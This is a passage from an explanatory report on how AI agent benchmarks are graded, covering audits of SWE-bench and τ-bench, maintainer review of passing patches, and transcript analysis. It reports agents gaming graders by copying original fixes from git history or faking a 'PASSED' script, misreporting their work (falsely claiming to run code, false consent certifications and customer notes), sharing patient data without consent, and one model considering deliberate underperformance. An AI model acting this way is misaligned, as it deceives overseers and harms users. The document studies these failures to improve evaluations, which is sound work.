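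That breadth wouldn't help Rosa's shop, because its claim is about its own customers, and programming contests are no evidence about refunds. The shop also doesn't need to test five scaffolds if it ships only one. It needs requests from many different customers, because next month's requests will differ from last month's, and enough trials to tell an agent that always pays refunds from one that usually does. If the developers later consider replacing the scaffold, they can run the old and new ones on the same requests and compare the results task by task.

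## Audits of benchmarks: graders that reject good work or accept bad work

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same requests is useful only if the grader judges the work correctly. If it rejects good work on some task, more trials will repeat the mistake, so someone has to review the work and grade it again. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly for benchmarks that test whether AI can fix software. They found many tests that fail correct solutions, and many passing solutions that the software's maintainers wouldn't accept.

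### How a past code change becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone reports a problem in a post called an issue. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with tests to show that it works. If the maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the project.

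SWE-bench covers 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests on the agent's code, and the agent has to pass both. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the agent broke anything else.

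This method saves the benchmark's makers from writing a grader for every task. But the programmer wrote the tests to check her own solution, so she could call her new functions by name. An agent working only from the issue can't know those names.

In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that the "copy" setting has no effect. While discussing the pull request, the maintainers agreed on the wording of a warning that the setting was unused and would be removed. The test requires that exact wording, so an agent would fail if it made the setting work or wrote the warning in its own words.

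OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers saw a serious problem, and kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33% on Verified. Some of that rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

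### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Eighteen months later, OpenAI checked the benchmark again by auditing the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other flaws.

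OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that a strong model often failed. Broken tests are a common reason for failing, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports as an earlier estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, now labels this one "Flawed".

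Choosing the problems this way also makes the audit much better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. If a test accepts almost anything, o3 will pass it in all 64 runs, and the reviewers will never see the problem.

One of the rejected solutions concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python project. A user complained that it ignored type hints, notes in the code that give the type of each variable. The user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String" for a variable "a" that holds text.

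Suppose an agent makes pyreverse read the type hints and put the types in the diagram, as the user asked, but does this entirely inside an existing function. The original programmer had put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name at the top. The agent's code has no such function, so Python stops with an error before running any test in the file, and the agent fails without any check of the diagram.

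A test that used pyreverse as its users do would run it on the example from the issue and look for the type in the output. It would also need to accept some variation, because the user asked only for "something like" his version. For example, it should probably also accept "str", Python's own name for text.

OpenAI also complained that models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions during training. This makes strict tests more harmful. A model that remembers the original solution can supply names that nobody could work out from the issue, so it can outscore a model that worked out a good solution of its own. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that the setting appeared around that version of the software.

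### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and more detailed descriptions. Five months later, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months.

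An automated filter analyzed each task, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34%. Overall, OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

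Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither total includes faults that the filter missed. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, which makes the two results less independent than they look.

The audit found faults that could make the benchmark reject good solutions or accept bad ones. Some tests enforced unstated details or requirements, as in the older benchmark, and some descriptions pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers listed insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. It's easier to notice that a test rejected a good solution than that it left something unchecked.

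The scores suggest that models were passing many broken tasks. If 30% of tasks were broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. To reach 80%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken tasks. Broken tasks may therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so adding 30 points to a published score would not correct it.

### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed

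SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired 391 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite.

Dan and colleagues had engineers apply one rule to the task descriptions, which must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original programmer produced it. One task asks for a scan of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test expects the scan to report the folder's name without its ending, so "Sample.app" becomes "Sample". The old description told agents to preserve names exactly, so they kept the ".app" and failed. The new one mentions removing the ending, and all five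 systems shown for this task then solved it.

To check each repair, the team gave the new description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. The team accepted the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is stronger than asking a reviewer whether a description looks complete, because a reviewer who knows the solution can supply missing details without noticing.

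If a test depended on how the original programmer happened to write the code, the team discarded the task rather than rewrite the test to fit the description. Making the test fair by changing the description would have given away the solution. They also discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little. One of these asked the agent to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happens when the cache reports an error, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

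Other repairs changed how the tests were run. The old grader crashed if an agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to edit, even when the agent's edit was part of a correct solution. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way before the repair and none after it. The old grader also ran in the environment the agent had used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without fixing anything. The new version copies the agent's changes into a clean environment and runs the tests there. It also cuts off internet access while the agent works. During the revision, one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

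One group of AI-assisted auditors compared each task's description with its tests and solution. A second group ran strong agents on every task and studied their failures, and found 39 flawed tasks that the first had missed. This may explain why the careful screening in 2024 let so many bad tests through. Someone reading a test next to the solution it was written for has to imagine other solutions that might fail, whereas running a strong agent produces one to test.

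The auditors also raised false alarms. Engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks and left 45 unchanged because the reported fault wasn't there. A team that uses AI to audit its evals will need time for a person to check the audit.

### Writing the hidden requirements into the prompt

The original SWE-Bench Pro added a list of requirements and the names of any new functions to each issue to avoid unfair tests. For pyreverse, such a list would require a function called `get_annotation`, which would make the test fair because every agent would know what the test needed to import.

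The list would also change the task, because it decides where the new code should go and whether a new function is needed at all, and those decisions are part of fixing the problem. A critic who checked 100 of the tasks complained that the lists often included far more than the tests needed, such as details that no test checked. An agent could score well by following a better programmer's design, but its users would normally write only the issue and would not see that performance.

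In one example from V2, the old description specified an update to a particular block of error-handling code inside a named function. The revised description requires only that an error from the encryption library reach the rest of the application as the application's own type of error. Both descriptions fit the same tests, but the second lets the agent decide how to implement the change.

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 22 tasks mainly for giving away the solution, compared with 141 in which the tests required something the description left out. The engineers rejected the auditors' complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints were about giving away the solution. The team behind these counts overlaps with the one that made the original benchmark, and "too much detail" is partly a matter of opinion. The counts still suggest that cutting the lists without changing the tests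 would have made the benchmark less fair.

Whether a name belongs in the description depends on what will use it. If other programs will call `get_annotation`, an agent needs to know the name. If only pyreverse will ever call it, the test should run pyreverse instead of calling the function directly. Rewriting the test fixes the unfairness without adding hints to the description, but it takes more work, and scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. That matters much more for a public benchmark with years of published results than for a company with its own eval, which can rerun the old version of its product on the new test.

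The developers at Rosa's shop could use the same shortcut to stop Eval A's false alarms, by instructing the agent to reply with exactly "Your refund of $40.00 has been processed." The eval would pass, but customers would get a stiff, uninformative message.

### The same fault outside coding

Graders for other kinds of work also reject solutions their designers didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that in a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one. The grader marked this as a failure because it accepted only the expected result.

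Anthropic treats this as a creative solution that a fixed eval couldn't recognise. It was better for the customer, but the airline has interests too. Suppose Rosa's shop lets customers exchange goods for 60 days but refunds them for only 30. An agent might help a customer on day 45 by exchanging his lamp for an identical one and then refunding the new lamp, which is still within the 30-day limit. Every step follows the written policy and the customer is delighted, but the shop probably didn't mean to offer this. The developers have to ask the shop before calling the failure a false alarm. If the shop accepts this use of the policy, the developers should change the grader; otherwise, the shop should change the policy, and the eval needs a task that tests the new wording.

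CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce scientific results, had simpler faults. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected rounded numbers, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so their exact results couldn't be reproduced. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%.

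The new scaffold may have contributed much of this 53-point rise, which people sometimes cite as an example of what bad grading can do. Anthropic gives only the scores before and after both changes. Regrading the first run's answers with the corrected grader would isolate the grader's effect. Running the new scaffold and applying the same grader would then show what the scaffold added. The repaired instructions need a third comparison, with new runs, because clearer instructions change what the agent does.

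Anthropic also reports that some of METR's tasks asked the agent to reach a certain score, while the grader required a higher one. Agents that aimed for the stated target failed, while agents that ignored it and kept improving their score passed. Like the tests that reward memory, these tasks could rank a worse-behaved model above a better-behaved one.

### Passing the tests and getting the change merged

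METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked for the opposite error, graders accepting bad work. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether an AI or a person had written it.

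The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original changes written by human programmers. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

Those two gaps imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of their attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The adjustment raises the 23% to 34%. But the baseline comes from only 47 human changes and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The tests still overstate how much of the work was ready to merge, but the headline figure makes the size of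 the overstatement look more certain than it is.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the grader was clearly wrong to accept them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who uses pyreverse to draw a diagram won't notice clumsy code, but the maintainers are also users of the change, and they have to read it and build on it for years. An eval for a company that wants maintainable code should count such a change as a failure, while an eval of a throwaway script need not.

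The study undermines the assumption that a model with a score of 60% can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after the maintainers comment on it. METR suspects that better prompts would fix many of the problems with style. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may do better.

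METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, across 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and they would merge a rejected change for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but that is still below the 35.5% of audited problems in which OpenAI found overly strict tests.

OpenAI's reviewers assessed whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected change was good enough to merge. A benchmark can have many unfair tests but few mergeable changes among those it rejects, because a change that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or may work but be too untidy to merge.

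*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around the stricter standard of whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. The benchmark comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a marking scheme that maintainers write for each task, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions. Epoch AI says there isn't enough information to judge the quality of that version.

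Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, solves 99.1% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. FrontierCode's stricter standard probably explains part of the difference, but its problems are also different and harder, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much work passes tests without being fit to merge. METR's design is better for measuring that because it applies both standards to the same changes.

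A maintainer's marking scheme can also reject good work, which is the fault it is meant to fix. "Follows the project's naming conventions" is a fair requirement, since an agent can learn the conventions by reading the code. But "Puts the logic in a separate helper function" may only describe how that maintainer would have done it. The test that Dan and colleagues used for their descriptions would work here too. Someone who hasn't seen the marking scheme would solve the problem well, and the maintainer would check that the scheme accepts the solution.

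### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The first round used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work.

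A model can meet 65% of the criteria while doing much less than 65% of the job. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only that the experiment ran, the results were complete and the report had a conclusion might have given it good marks, but someone who understood the subject could see that the conclusion was wrong.

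Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The index could still be accurate, because it averages over many abilities, and two models with the same average can differ widely on the mix that one employer needs. The number of tasks is also small, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. Still, Epoch's own work gave it a reason to prefer one model that it would not have found in its index.

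No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them is sensible for a capability eval, but it leaves only tasks that models fail, so the result doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

### What expert regrading can establish

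A single example is enough to prove that a test is faulty. If the test for the pyreverse problem rejects a solution that an expert has confirmed works, the test is too strict. Likewise, the tests for the cache check too little if a useless cache passes them.

Estimating how often a grader is wrong is harder, because the estimate depends on which work the experts see. Suppose Rosa's shop has 1,000 stored trials, of which 900 passed and 100 failed. The developers reread all 100 failures and find that 20 were good, so 20% of the failures were false alarms. They have learned nothing about misses, the bad trials that passed, so they also reread 50 randomly chosen passes and find no faults. Nearly 6% of the passes could still be misses, which would mean the eval passed about 50 bad trials, compared with the 80 it correctly failed.

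Most teams check only the failures, since those are what they want to explain, so they can find good work that the grader rejected but not bad work that it accepted. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation. METR's study has roughly the opposite one, with 265 passes and 31 failures.

Experts also disagree with each other and with their past decisions. In the clearest example, maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had merged. They weren't careless, since they rated those same human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and they mostly differed over the last details. A team can measure this disagreement by mixing in work it has already accepted, unlabeled, and counting how often reviewers reject it. If two reviewers at Rosa's shop would each fail a third of the replies that customers were happy with, a similar failure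 rate for a new model wouldn't show that its replies were worse.

Disagreements between reviewers are easier to use when the reviewers give their reasons. If one writes "The refund went to the wrong card", that is a fault in any version of the agent. "I would have apologised first" may be a requirement of the shop or only the reviewer's taste, and the shop has to decide which before anyone adds it to a grader.

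Even when experts agree about a piece of work, they are predicting what would happen if someone used it. In METR's study, maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. None of the changes went into a live project, so nobody could observe whether a hidden bug would appear later or whether an ugly function would cause trouble.

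The shop's developers can also use the 20 good trials that the eval rejected, and any bad ones it passed, to test the next version of the grader.

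## What agent transcripts show that outcome scores miss

Even if a grader judges finished work perfectly, its score doesn't show how the agent produced that work. An agent may reach the right result by luck, by finding the answer key, or by breaking a rule. A capable agent may also fail because of a fault in the evaluation harness. These cases are the most serious objection to testing only what users need and ignoring how the system works. Since 2025, several research groups have read transcripts to find out how often they occur.

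*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a lucky pass on τ-bench. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a plane ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered her a new flight for $186, which the policy did allow. The model playing the customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. It passed because the grader expected an unchanged database, and it would have failed if it had booked the flight she accepted.

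For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts and many published reports, and sorted the problems they found by the assumption each one undermines.

- **The score reflects what the agent can do.** It is too high if the agent looks up the answers or edits the scoring code, and too low if a tool is missing, the agent refuses the task, or it deliberately does badly.
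- **The ability carries over to real use.** It may not if the agent runs into time limits or pop-ups, or writes working code that nobody would merge.
- **The agent is safe to deploy.** A correct result can hide a forbidden or costly action.

The taxonomy lists problems that have occurred without estimating how often they occur, but some of the cases are large. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites an audit of 6,390 transcripts by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one model had refused about 30% of its tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. An outcome score counts those refusals as inability. Transcripts can also reveal flaws that could inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports finding from transcripts that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds contained examples from the benchmark itself. The paper dropped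 the affected agent from its analysis, although the agent's evaluation was already finished.

### Twenty-five faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that better agents failed relatively more often. The second pattern is suspicious because agents may be failing those tasks for following the policy correctly.

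GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the failed runs, along with the policy and the expected answer. They were to attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had obeyed the policy, had reasonably done what the customer wanted, and had failed because of the answer key, the database or unclear instructions. The researchers then checked every task themselves.

Reviewers found faults in 25 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket without a qualifying reason. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Only the transcripts showed that agents had refused some cancellations because the policy required it.

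Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding five times out of five) from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe this gap as the benchmark under-eliciting performance by nearly 50%. The faulty and sound halves have 25 tasks each, so pass^5 on the faulty half must have averaged about 1.6% ((40.0 + 1.6)/2 = 20.8).

The result doesn't show that agents would pass repaired versions of the tasks. The search also started from failures, and removing tasks that agents fail raises a score even if the tasks are sound. But researchers at Amazon had earlier reviewed the tasks manually and flagged 24, and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 20 of the same tasks before learning of that review. The two LLM judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, but the researchers considered roughly a third and a quarter of those, respectively, to be sound.

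One objection to reading transcripts is that a properly built benchmark would make it unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do. The evidence from τ-bench partly supports both views, since better tasks would fix all 25 faults while still grading outcomes, but people found those faults by studying what agents did.

Transcripts can also separate serious failures from minor ones. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An outcome grader records the same failure when an agent forgets to add a suitcase, which an airline would mind much less.

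### Passing by finding the answer

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They confirmed a violation only if the transcript contained evidence that the agent had knowingly used an improper method that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade.

On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% of the passed tasks that were compared, and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, the model read the project's git history, the record of changes to its code, which contained the original programmer's fix.

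The newest models may be better behaved, but Luo and colleagues don't claim this, because access to the history and the internet differed between runs. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted. This explains only a little of the drop in violations for Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 still had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. This is their answer to the argument that "a win is a win" because a programmer with a broken program might be delighted that the agent found an existing fix. A score earned by copying a fix misleads anyone who relies on it to predict how the agent will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

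A repair must keep the agent from getting the answer by any route, so banning a particular command wouldn't be enough. On one task, three models found the same robot description in different online repositories, so the repair had to cut off internet access rather than block one address. On another, the repair blocked the git history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore test a repair by replaying the old exploit and also letting fresh agents attempt the task.

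### How often successful runs break rules

Estimates of rule-breaking vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks transcripts against them. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) runs 14 models three times on each of 47 simulations built from real cases in which advocates helped patients get care.

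| | Successful runs | Runs with a violation | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 58 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench | 83% | Breaking any rule taken from the instructions, or skipping a predicted step |
| Cao and colleagues | Those of three models on τ-bench | 27% to 78%, depending on the model | Breaking or misstating policy, false statements, ignoring the customer's wishes or questions |
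| Vasudevan and colleagues | 921 by 14 models | 28% | Acting without permission or evidence, or doing something prohibited |

The 83% is the least alarming of these figures. In one run, the agent cancelled two duplicate flights at a customer's request, and the tool flagged it for remarking that her itinerary now made more sense, because the instructions forbid subjective comments. The most common violation in Claude's runs, 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. But the tool also found seven instances of another model, o4-mini, changing accounts without authenticating the customer. The rate gives minor and serious violations the same weight, so it is a poor measure of danger.

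Cao and colleagues found more serious cases. When one customer claimed to be a Gold member, GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as "regular", but still passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, but the colleague might well have paid her compensation she wasn't owed. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. An LLM judge flagged these runs, and the researchers confirmed by hand 124 of the 131 airline cases it flagged.

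In *BABA-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 achieved every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, more than any other model, but it did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of its runs. Across all runs, successful or not, agents shared patients' information without consent 584 times. Agents weren't saving effort by breaking rules. When the same model broke a rule in one run of a case but not in another, the run that broke the rule took six more steps on average.

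Some of these failures may reflect unclear rules. The agents never saw the list of required permissions and had to rely on general guides, which they could choose to open. In seven hard cases, agents reached every outcome in 52 runs but broke a rule in all 52, usually by missing the same permission. However, Vasudevan and colleagues had verified that every case could be completed without a violation, and some of the violations are hard to excuse. In one case, all 16 otherwise successful runs made a false statement on a consent form. In the run the researchers describe in detail, Opus 5 ticked a box certifying that the patient had reviewed when his consent would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him.

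Rule checkers also give false alarms. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) tested a small model on tasks containing planted malicious instructions. Most of the model's successful runs made no forbidden calls, but 71 did, and in 26 of those the call did something the user had requested.

### Scoring the steps themselves

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026, Findings of EACL) proposes making an agent's steps part of its score, using a checklist of recommended steps for each task. An LLM judge reads the whole transcript and answers yes or no to each item. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and important items can carry more weight.

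The test used 15 GAIA questions, 5 new ones, 133 checklist items and three models. One question asked how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1 answered correctly and satisfied 11 of the 12 items, missing the last because it added five numbers itself instead of running code. That item carried extra weight, which lowered the model's score from 92 to 84. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. o3-mini scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, chose the wrong race, and falsely reported running code. In other transcripts, agents took an answer from a picture's caption without analysing the picture, or read a paper's abstract instead of the paper.

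Pretending to run code is a real fault, because anyone relying on the work would believe that a calculation had taken place, but correctly adding five small numbers without a calculator is not. Gritta and colleagues argue that skipping the calculator was a deviation because the step was mandatory, and they set aside whether the agent should have needed it. Scored this way, compliance is partly a measure of agreement with whoever wrote the checklist. An agent that found one page with the whole season's results could lose points for skipping searches it no longer needed. The study is also too small to establish whether compliance leads to better answers. On the GAIA questions, o3-mini got six right with a weighted compliance score of 44, while GPT-4.1-mini got five right with a score of 70.

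Anthropic advises against requiring tool calls in a fixed order, because agents regularly find valid approaches the eval's designers didn't anticipate. Mullen and Gunderman, writing for Google, accept a strict check on a tool call when a simple task has one best solution. For complex tasks, they recommend judging whether the chosen steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". Both recommendations apply essentially the same argument to agents that others make against change-detector tests.

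The two companies disagree about which steps an agent should fail for skipping, but neither opposes reading transcripts. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. People can read them to check whether an eval works without requiring the agent to take any extra steps to pass, and doing so was enough to expose the faults in τ-bench Airline.

### Which steps belong in the grader

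A reasonable rule is to grade a step if someone affected by the system would object to its absence even when the result was the same. That person might be the customer, the company, or a stranger whose data the agent handles. The grading criteria should specify what must or must not happen, but not how the system achieves it.

| In the transcript | Who would object? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
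| The agent added numbers without a calculator | Nobody, if the total is right | The total |
| The agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in one message | Nobody | Nothing |
| The agent sent medical records without asking | The patient | Records go only to people the patient has approved |
| The agent deleted files without asking | Their owner | Nothing irreversible happens before the owner agrees |

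Eval B's identity check already has this form. *BABA-Bench* applies the idea more widely. Its software checks whether each action is permitted when the agent takes it, but doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps, and a requirement can have several acceptable end states. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, attaches prohibitions to 165 of its 555 tasks. These prohibitions cover actions the agent must not take, values it must not enter and records it must not change. Agents respected all the prohibitions on 85% to 95% of those tasks, depending on the model.

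A constraint can also be so strict that it makes a task impossible. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a check for this. Eight models attempted each of 648 tasks up to four times, and on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without a violation. On 35 tasks, agents succeeded but always broke a rule. Either the rule blocks the only way to finish, or all the models tend to break it unnecessarily. A person can find out which by trying to complete the task within the rules.

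### When a step only stands in for safety

In Sharma and colleagues' example, the agent cancelled the two duplicate flights but didn't look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The tool counted this as a fault, and Sharma and colleagues point out that in real use a cancellation can fail silently. But a second lookup would have mattered to the customer only as a way to make sure the flights were cancelled, and they were.

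The grader therefore does not require the lookup. Instead, a new task tests for the danger that the lookup guards against. The cancellation tool reports success without cancelling anything, and the agent fails if it tells the customer that her flights are cancelled. It could pass by looking up the reservations or by noticing that no refund had arrived. Without such a task, an outcome eval would not detect an agent that never checks, because the tool always works in the test.

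Reproducing a failure in a test is impractical if the failure is too rare or too complicated. Passengers would object to a pilot who skipped the pre-flight checks even after a safe landing, because one safe landing is weak evidence about the next flight. When the people affected care about the step itself, as they do here, the grader should check for it.

A grader that checks a proxy can also pass a run that didn't meet the real requirement. In the patient's case, a grader that looked for a ticked box on the consent form would have passed the false certification. The patient needed to know when his consent would end and how to withdraw it, so the grader has to check that the agent told him both and that he agreed.

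### When the harm leaves no trace in the final state

The same patient wanted a mobility scooter and had allowed the agent to contact only his primary care office. The agent booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and claimed that he had consented. The final booking is exactly what a successful run should produce. The patient would certainly object, so under the rule the grader should check for consent, but checking the final bookings can't reveal that it was missing.

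*BABA-Bench* catches the violation because it logs every exchange and checks permission when the exchange happens. The developers could replace the agent's model, prompts and tools, and the check would still work as long as the agent's messages to other people passed through the same log. Similarly, when GPT-5 wrote its note about the Gold member, the database was correct, but a colleague received a false statement. An eval's outcome should include everything that left the system as well as the state of its records.

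*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits they were given, and its automatic check missed 331 of 558 violations. In 46 of those, the agent obtained the answer through a forbidden action but never submitted it, so a text search of the transcript would have found the answer. The other 285 left no such text, and an LLM judge had to decide from the context whether the agent had exceeded its limits. Checking some constraints will therefore require an LLM judge, which makes mistakes, so a person should review its verdicts before they are used to block a release.

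An agent can also consider misconduct without committing it. Kirgis and colleagues mention a run in which o3 thought about deliberately underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. Marking that run as a failure would wrongly suggest a problem with the product, since nobody was harmed. A safety team would still want to know about the run, because the next one might end differently. The team can report such transcripts separately from the pass rate.

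## What happens to evals when models are replaced and products are in use

A company that uses a language model through an API can be moved to a different model without changing anything itself. In 2023, requests for "gpt-3.5-turbo" went to whichever version OpenAI was serving under that name. OpenAI also kept dated copies, called snapshots, for a few months, so researchers could measure what an update had changed.

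### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. One set was 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. The prompt asked for only the code, and the researchers submitted each reply unedited. GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems in March and 10% in June.

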